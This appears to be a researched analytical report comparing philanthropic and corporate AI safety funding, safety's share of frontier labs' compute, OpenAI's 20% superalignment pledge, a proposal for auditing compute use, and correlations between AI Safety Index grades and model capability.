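Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, compiles estimates for the main funders. This table omits two smaller funds, which would hardly change the totals.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
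| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Manifund and BlueDot Impact | $6m | $10m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m |
| **Total** | **$541m** | **$1,780m** |

One American organisation, Coefficient Giving, gave about four times the combined yearly budgets of AISI and CAISI. Britain leads the United States in government funding for AI safety, but counting Coefficient Giving's grants as American investment would put the United States well ahead.

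The 2025 total fits an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers direct "hundreds of millions of dollars a year" (Hazell, 2026, *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*). The 2026 figures are much less certain. Longview's $350 million comes from doubling the money it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. The figure for Coefficient Giving is firmer, because a member of its staff also expects about $1 billion in AI grants from its main funding partner (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*).

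Some of the money appears twice. For instance, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants. The bulletin's compiler thinks such overlaps do not change the overall picture, which seems right because the regranting organisations are small.

It is hard to decide what to count as safety. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. Macroscopic also funds work on the welfare of AI systems, which aims to protect AI rather than people from harm. Leaving out only the OpenAI Foundation would lower the 2026 total to $1.53 billion. The 2025 estimate for Coefficient Giving, however, may be too low because it covers only the grants that the organisation made public.

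A grant made for safety can also help a capability developer. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory. One reader of lukeprog's post wrote that the grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Whatever the grant did for safety, some of the money probably helped build OpenAI into a company that now makes some of the world's most powerful models.

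### Money that funders cannot spend quickly

Larger charitable budgets do not immediately turn into safety research. According to lukeprog, too few people can find and assess projects, and when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually "just sit in an account for another year".

The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. lukeprog replied that groups may have unmet needs because they want a wider mix of funders, because the extra work would fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because nobody has had time to look at them again. The last reason supports the claim that there is a shortage of grantmakers. The second suggests that some of the money is unspent for lack of good enough projects, which more grantmakers would not necessarily find.

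Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, extrapolated from earlier counts to estimate that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety. The $1.78 billion expected in 2026 would be nearly $1.3 million for each of them, and many already have salaries from companies or governments. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 is probably too low. Even with twice as many people, the existing field looks too small to spend that much in a year, unless a lot of the money goes to computing power or recruiting. The 2026 total is therefore better evidence of how much donors want to spend than of how much safety work will get done.

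### Fortunes made in AI

About four-fifths of the expected 2026 total comes from funders with investment ties to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences, and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) also invested in that round. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving.

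Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and was a billionaire long before Anthropic existed, so we can't conclude that AI companies generated four-fifths of the money. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are the clearest case of safety money that rises and falls with the value of an AI company.

This dependence creates a positive link between capability and safety investment, because a boom in AI makes the donors richer. The link applies to the industry as a whole and gives no reason to expect the company with the most computing power to have the largest safety budget. A crash in AI shares could also reduce safety grants just when struggling developers were looking for savings. And a research group that relies on grants from the OpenAI Foundation might hesitate to publish a damaging report on OpenAI.

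### Comparison with corporate investment

Global corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025. The charitable total for AI safety that year equaled 0.09% of that amount, or 0.11% with the budgets of AISI and CAISI added.

The ratio is hard to interpret because the $581.7 billion could be too high or too low as a measure of investment in AI capability. Figures for corporate investment usually include mergers and acquisitions, which change who owns an AI company but don't add chips or researchers. They also include investment in firms that only apply AI, for example to insurance claims. But they usually leave out the huge capability investment that the largest technology companies make when they spend their own revenue on data centres.

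Funding figures are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. A company may spend the money from one funding round over several years, while a charity's grant might pay for six months of someone's salary. Similarly, Stanford HAI compares $20.4 billion of American public investment over twelve years with $285.9 billion of private investment in a single year. That makes the private sum about 14 times as large, but it is about 49 times as large as public spending in 2024 alone.

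Changes in the ratio may be more informative than its level, provided the definitions stay the same. If charities give the expected $1.78 billion in 2026, their giving will have more than tripled in a year. Corporate investment would have to reach about $1.9 trillion to keep the ratio at 0.09%. If it fell short of that, charitable safety money would have grown faster than corporate AI investment (an elasticity above 1), though from a very low base and for only one year.

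The most serious flaw in this comparison is that the $581.7 billion includes the companies' own safety spending, but the safety total does not. If companies spent 1% of that investment on safety, it would come to $5.8 billion, more than ten times what the charities gave.

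## What AI companies spend on safety and on capability

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. At its current rate of spending, that probably comes to more than $1 billion a year, about three times what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. Its safety investment has therefore grown along with its capability investment, but one week of data can't show whether safety's share has risen or fallen. Estimates of other developers' total compute don't divide it between safety and capability.

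### Anthropic's 6%

The estimate comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic regards compute as one of the easiest inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

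EconoTimes reports that research driven by AI used about 12% of the same total, twice as much as safety. The two shares may overlap, since AI agents can also do safety research.

The scope of the 6% depends on what Anthropic means by safety work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap divides the company's safety goals into four areas: security (preventing the theft or sabotage of models), safeguards (preventing dangerous use), alignment (preventing models from causing harm on their own) and policy. If the estimate follows the same division, it mostly reflects alignment and safeguards, because policy staff need hardly any chips.

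Safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't measure the whole safety effort. Anthropic itself gave this warning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. If each capability researcher used three times as much compute as each safety researcher, a 6% share of compute for safety would mean that 16% of the researchers worked on safety. If each capability researcher used ten times as much, it would mean that 39% did.

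A count of safety staff would settle this. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, but that number covers every job.

One week is also a poor sample, because large training runs start and stop. If safety research steadily uses 5 units of compute and capability research uses 60 in a quiet week, safety's share is 7.7%. If a large training run then raises capability research to 95 units, the share falls to 5% with no cut to safety research. Anthropic also chose the week and did the counting itself.

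### Safety's share of all compute

Converting 6% of research compute into a share of all compute requires assuming how much of the total goes to research. Gan's model of a single company starts with 55%, and Larsen and Dean's example uses 68%, but neither figure is a measurement of Anthropic.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the three months to September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI.

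| Assumed share of compute that goes to research | Safety's share of all compute | Safety compute in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3.3% | about $330m |
| 68% | 4.1% | about $410m |

These amounts are based on the assumptions that the July week was typical of the quarter and that a unit of compute costs the same whatever it is used for. Even the lower amount, which excludes salaries, is about 60% of what the main charitable funders gave to AI safety in all of 2025.

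It probably also leaves out the misuse filters that run while customers use Claude. If those filters take 4% of all compute, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the safety share roughly doubles, to between 7% and 8%.

### What Anthropic's filing adds

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies submit before selling shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company had an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion, and compute and infrastructure made up a little over half of that.

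The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor measure of investment. Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares.

Even the $8.945 billion overstates capability investment, because it includes the cost of serving customers. If capability research took between 50% and 64% of compute, as in the two illustrative splits, it cost between $4.5 billion and $5.7 billion in those six months.

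None of the figures that Nolan and EconoTimes report from the filing separates safety spending from capability spending. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense, but not the purpose of the research. Anthropic's legal form doesn't fix a safety budget either. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, but it can do that at many levels of safety spending.

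The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has reason to do that in a document written for investors, so the filing's tone is weak evidence about the budget. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, or twenty years of spending at the latest rate. If safety kept its share of 3.3% to 4.1%, it would receive $26 billion to $33 billion of that. A drop of one percentage point in that share would reduce the amount by $8 billion.

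Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect that share. It warned investors that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they thought the company wasn't living up to it.

### How much compute the other developers have

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are publicly traded, so they publish accounts, but those accounts also cover advertising, cloud services and rockets. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) offers a closer measure of capability investment. It estimates how much compute each frontier developer could use at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

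| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo about its rival, and one known data centre |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Two known data centres |
| Google DeepMind | perhaps just under 2 million | A guess that it uses slightly under half of Google's chips |
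| Meta Superintelligence Labs | probably fewer than OpenAI | Meta owned 2.3 million, which its advertising systems also use |

These totals include compute for serving customers, and some are very rough. Anthropic had over 70% of OpenAI's electrical capacity at the end of 2025, according to the OpenAI memo, but its cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply towards the end of the year, which would explain part of the gap.

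It is also uncertain what a developer's compute total should include. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether that compute belongs in the developers' totals. Including it would raise Anthropic's total by roughly a quarter. The higher estimate of its safety share would then fall from 4.1% to 3.3%, even though its safety researchers would have the same amount of compute.

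AI companies also rent compute to rivals. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the ranking at the end of 2025 was soon out of date.

Spending figures give a rough check on growth. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

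This comparison has no safety figures for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers, and no compute totals for the Chinese developers. A missing safety figure is not evidence of whether a company spends a lot or a little on safety.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. It pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to do this work.

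Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get compute. Later that month, people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to delivering the 20%. They also thought OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate that figure.

In August 2024, after American senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the company. The 2023 wording referred to compute OpenAI had already secured, so the amount was fixed. Altman's wording can be read as a share of whatever compute OpenAI has at the time, which could be a vastly different amount.

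Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute show how much the two readings differ. The table uses OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 to approximate what it had "secured" that July. The true base could be larger if it included chips on order.

| End of year | OpenAI's compute (H100-equivalents) | 20% of the 2023 base | That amount as a share of current compute | 20% of current compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
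| 2023 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 5% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 20,000 | 1.2% | 340,000 |

By the end of 2025, a company keeping the second promise would give safety 17 times as much compute as one keeping the first. The first promise has an elasticity of 0 and the second an elasticity of 1.

Altman's version is also looser because "safety efforts" across a company can include misuse filters and the training that makes a chatbot polite, whereas the superalignment team worked on one research problem. OpenAI could therefore reach 20% partly by relabelling work it would have done anyway. Neither version is a report of compute actually used, so OpenAI's pledge can't be treated as a second measurement alongside Anthropic's 6%.

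### Which work counts as safety

Spending on training a model to follow instructions is the hardest to classify as safety or capability. Developers do much of this training after the main training run, in a stage called post-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that post-training can improve a model's reasoning or stop it from going along with malicious requests. A single run can do both, and there's no obvious way to divide its cost between safety and capability.

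Interpretability research is easier to classify as safety work, but it may also improve capability. For example, an engineer who learns why a model fails at arithmetic may be able to fix the problem.

Misuse filters protect the public, but they also let a company sell a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release. Developing a filter is research, while running it is a cost of serving customers, and that cost grows with the number of customers even if nobody in the company becomes more concerned about safety.

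Tests for dangerous capabilities are a form of safety work, but companies can also use the results to make their models better. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a computer network also measures how good it is at programming.

Monitoring a company's own AI agents raises the same problem as filters. One of Anthropic's systems checks agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026, it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, 凤凰网 reports. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer. This monitoring will need more compute as Anthropic hands more research to agents.

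The choice of definition can easily double a safety share. Suppose a company divides 100 units of research compute like this:

| Work | Compute | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building stronger models | 88 | Capability | Capability |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 6 | Capability | Safety |
| Interpretability | 2 | Safety | Safety |
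| Developing misuse filters | 2 | Safety | Safety |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 2 | Safety | Safety |
| **Safety share** | | **6%** | **12%** |

The choice of definition affects elasticity even more. If the company then doubles its compute for building stronger models, quadruples its compute for instruction training and changes nothing else, safety compute stays at 6 units on the narrow definition, so the elasticity is 0. On the broad definition, safety compute rises from 12 to 30 units while capability compute only doubles, so the elasticity is ln 2.5 / ln 2 = 1.3.

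### Larsen and Dean's proposal for logging compute

Larsen and Dean want companies to use the narrow kind of definition. They count as capability any compute that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Their proposal of November 2026 has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the type of chip and the hours used. Research entries also record the code and data. Entries for customer use record the model, and whether the results feed back into training.
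2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into capability and other work, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of some non-capability projects.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In a hypothetical disclosure from a company that isn't slowing down, capability takes 66% of all compute, with 64% for capability research and 2% for customer use that the company later trains on. In a similar example for a company that has slowed down, capability takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. These figures show what a disclosure might look like and are not estimates for any real company.

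The project descriptions in step 3 are an easy way to check for mislabelling. Larsen and Dean suggest choosing about 30 projects at random, giving bigger projects a higher chance of selection. If 10% of the supposedly non-capability compute were capability work, the chance of drawing at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If only 2% were mislabelled, it would be 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, and a company trying to hide capability work would word that description carefully.

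Larsen and Dean don't consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat, for instance by running experiments on someone else's chips. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all compute, it's tolerable for checking whether capability's share has fallen from 66% to 20%. But research outside capabilities takes only 4% of compute in their first example, so the error could be larger than all the compute used for safety research.

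They also want companies to put the figures in a document with legal consequences. Companies could start by including them in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and later move them to their financial disclosures, where misleading investors carries heavier penalties.

Confidentiality could limit what auditors can tell the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was able to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Compute shares should be easier to publish than research secrets, but an auditor might be allowed to confirm a total without publishing the list of projects behind it.

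### Amounts, shares and elasticity

The firmest conclusion is that Anthropic has almost certainly increased its investment in both safety and capability, so the elasticity is positive. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, now spends close to $40 billion a year. If 6% of research compute goes to safety, safety compute now costs more than all compute did in 2023, as long as research takes at least 18% of the total. If the safety share is only 3%, research would need to take at least 36%.

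Whether it is above or below 1 depends on the safety share in 2023. The next table assumes that research's share of compute spending hasn't changed since then and counts all non-safety research compute as capability.

| Safety's share of research compute in 2023, if it was | Elasticity from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 |
| 3% | 1.2 |
| 6% | 1.0 |
| 12% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.7 |

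Capability spending grew so much that the elasticity would still be 0.7 even if the safety share fell from 20% to 6%. The elasticity can therefore be high during such a boom even when the share falls steeply.

Companies cannot be compared on their safety shares because only one share has been measured. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 times Anthropic's compute, using the low estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI could therefore match the amount of compute Anthropic gives safety at a 4.1% share by giving safety 2.4% of its own. Whether OpenAI gives more or less than that is unknown.

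More figures from Anthropic would help, but comparing one week with another a year later wouldn't be enough. If its research compute doubles by July 2027, a safety share of 7% in the week measured would give an elasticity of 1.2, and a share of 5% would give 0.7. The start of one large training run could account for the whole difference, so Anthropic would need to publish averages over a quarter or longer and define safety the same way each time.

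## Testing the link across companies with safety ratings

AI companies with more capable models tend to get better safety ratings. The rank correlation between the two is 0.95 for nine leading developers, far higher than among the leading countries. Ratings are less closely linked to computing power, which has been estimated for only five of the nine. All nine companies get mediocre or poor grades, so a company can rank first on safety without doing well.

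### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades the safety practices of nine companies. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws |
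| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules for identifying and handling dangers |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more powerful AI |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, lobbying |

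The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports. They also sent the companies 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who worked on several of the race models described earlier. The reviewers judged companies against fixed standards, not against each other, and they decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered.

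Each letter grade has a value, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

| Company | Score | Grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
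|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
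| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, although one passage in the index lists it as a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba have nearly the same score.

No company does well on existential safety. Six of the nine fail, and the reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Reviewers also doubted the main research approaches. Interpretability, for example, might reveal that a model is dangerous without preventing it from causing harm.

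None of the nine companies had run a controlled experiment on how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Four, including the top three, have also weakened earlier promises to pause development.

### Capability and safety ratings

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, giving more weight to those that best separate strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The next table uses each company's highest ECI score among models released by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The column d is the capability rank minus the safety rank.

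| Company | Model | ECI | Capability rank | Safety rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 150.7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
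| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 7 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 133 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 6, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (9 × 80) = 0.95.

With nine companies, a correlation must reach about 0.70 to pass the usual 5% test. Chance alone would produce agreement this close only about once in 5,700 tries. No company is more than one place out of position. (This correlation and those below are calculations from the published figures, not findings of the institute or Epoch AI.)

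The capability ranks are less certain than they appear in the table. Only 4.3 points separate the four companies ranked from Alibaba to xAI, and Epoch AI's margins of error for them overlap. If their order were reversed, the correlation would still be 0.85. Mistral's rank is based on a model from May 2025, whose score comes from Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* page. A newer model would need to score about 16 points higher to overtake xAI. If it overtook DeepSeek as well, the correlation would be 0.90.

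The link remains when the leading companies are removed. Without Anthropic, the squared rank differences among the other eight companies add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/504 = 0.95. Without the top three, the sum is still 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/210 = 0.89, which just reaches the threshold for six companies. The companies differ much more from one another than the ten leading countries did, and a wider range makes a correlation easier to find.

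The institute chose the nine companies mainly for their capability but required that each of three continents be represented. The index therefore leaves out some strong developers, such as Moonshot, a Chinese company whose Kimi K2.6 model scores 151.4, higher than Z.ai's model at the time. Adding one highly capable company with a very low safety rating would weaken the correlation.

### Other measures of capability

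Companies can inflate their benchmark scores by training their models to do well on those tests. Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them, avoids that problem but rewards answers that people like. Stanford HAI reports Arena scores from March 2026 for six of the companies. Anthropic led with 1,503. xAI scored 1,495, one point more than Google, and OpenAI came fourth with 1,481. The two Chinese companies were further behind, Alibaba with 1,449 and DeepSeek with 1,424.

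The correlation between Arena scores and the safety ratings is 0.60, well below the 0.89 needed for statistical significance with six companies. With the ECI instead of Arena, the correlation for the same six companies is 0.89. Most of the difference comes from xAI, which ranks second on Arena and last of the six on the ECI. But only 22 Arena points separate the top four companies, so their order is weak evidence of which is more capable.

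Rankings from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, give an intermediate correlation with the safety ratings. In September, Meta was third on its index, followed by xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. According to a copy of the release in the newsletter The Code, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first with 53 points, while Alibaba's best open model scored 40 and DeepSeek's scored 36. If Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral take the last three places in that order, the correlation is 0.83. Nearly all of the decline from 0.95 comes from Google's fall to sixth of the nine companies compared and xAI's rise to fourth.

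Capability and safety ratings are therefore positively linked on all three measures, but 0.95 is probably too high as a general estimate.

### Computing power and safety ratings

Computing power is a closer measure of a company's investment in capability than its models' test scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of the companies used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents. These figures update the earlier estimates for the end of 2025.

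| Company | Central estimate | 90% range | Compute rank | Safety rank among the five | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 5 | 5 | 0 |

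The correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.70. With five companies, only perfect agreement would be statistically significant. The ranges also overlap so much that the true order could differ. For instance, if Meta had slightly more compute than Anthropic, the correlation would drop to 0.40.

Without Anthropic, the two rankings are identical, but four companies are too few for even an exact match to be statistically significant. Without the top three companies, only Meta and xAI remain.

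If Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral each have less compute than xAI, we can put limits on the correlation for all nine companies. The order of those four is unknown, but trying every order gives the highest and lowest possible correlations.

| Companies included | Correlation with ECI | Correlation with compute | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.95 | 0.67 to 0.90 | 0.70 |
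| Without Anthropic | 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Without the top three | 0.89 | 0.03 to 0.83 | 0.89 |

The assumption is plausible because, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Alibaba has a large cloud business and may use more compute than xAI, but ranking it just above xAI leaves the nine-company result within the same range.

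Computing power probably goes with better ratings across the whole group. Below the top three, there may be no link at all.

### xAI, Meta and Mistral

xAI has the resources of a frontier developer and a failing grade. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also found that xAI's framework names nobody to make the final decision and doesn't say how a dangerous test result would affect a release. Reports that its Grok model produced sexual images of children contributed to its F on current harms.

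xAI looks like an exception when the measure is chips, Arena scores or Artificial Analysis's index, but hardly on the ECI, where it ranks eighth, close to its seventh place on safety. Safety practice may depend on the same research staff and organisation that produce strong models, and chips alone don't supply either. That would fit the weaker correlation with compute, but not xAI's high ranks on Arena and Artificial Analysis's index.

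Meta ranks fourth on safety, on the ECI and on compute, so its rank fits the pattern, but its safety score is low for the amount of compute it has. Meta's AI lab had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic, while its safety score is half of Anthropic's. The reviewers praised its framework's analysis of threats but criticised its undisclosed thresholds and the board's lack of power over releases. They also marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company.

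Mistral comes last even though it is based in France, which scores well above the United States on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The four highest-rated companies all have American owners. Mistral has not published a safety framework, and the reviewers said its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

Mistral ranks lowest on both capability and safety, which fits the pattern across companies. Its safety grade doesn't show that European regulation has failed, because the institute collected its evidence while companies were still preparing for EU deadlines. Enforcement could raise the grade later.

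### Grades since 2024

The first edition of the AI Safety Index, in 2024, gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F, according to United Nations University. Later scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
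| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.33 (F) |

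Anthropic has led every edition, and its score has barely changed since mid-2025. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in 2026, but its score fell by only 0.03 points.

The institute keeps most indicators the same so that readers can compare editions, but in 2026 it added two under current harms, on safety incidents and military use. Trager also joined the panel, and the number of companies grew from six in 2024 to nine. Small changes in score could therefore come from the method or from different reviewers. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then halved within a year, which suggests that scores based on very little evidence are unstable.

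xAI's fall is too large and too widespread to blame on the two new indicators. It already had an F on current harms in the winter. Between the two editions it fell from D to F on governance and from C to D on information sharing, and it did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Meta improved mainly on safety frameworks, from D+ to C−, and on information sharing, from D− to D+. It did so despite falling from D+ to D− on current harms.

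Meta's and xAI's capability changed in the same direction as their safety ratings. At the start of December 2025, Meta's best model dated from April 2025 and scored 132 on the ECI, the lowest score among the eight companies then in the index. By June 2026, Meta had risen to fourth on capability and from sixth to fourth on safety. xAI fell from fourth to eighth on capability and from fourth to seventh on safety.

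The overall correlation was lower in the winter edition. When the eight companies are ranked by their best models in early December 2025, the squared differences between their capability and safety ranks add up to 24. This gives a ρ of 1 − 144/504, or about 0.71, just short of the 0.74 needed for significance. Google DeepMind led on capability but was third on safety. The rise to 0.95 half a year later came partly from changes in capability rankings rather than from better safety practice.

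### SaferAI and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. Its ratings are not an independent check on the AI Safety Index, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the index's safety frameworks domain and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied. The institute's own panel decides the grades, so agreement between the two would show that different people read the same documents similarly.

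The grades in that domain do allow a narrower test on SaferAI's criteria, and their correlation with the ECI is 0.87. Most of the difference in grades comes from whether a company has published a framework. Five have, and the other four get credit for little more than signing voluntary commitments and having safety teams. xAI is again the main exception to the correlation, because it has a framework and higher-ranked Chinese companies do not.

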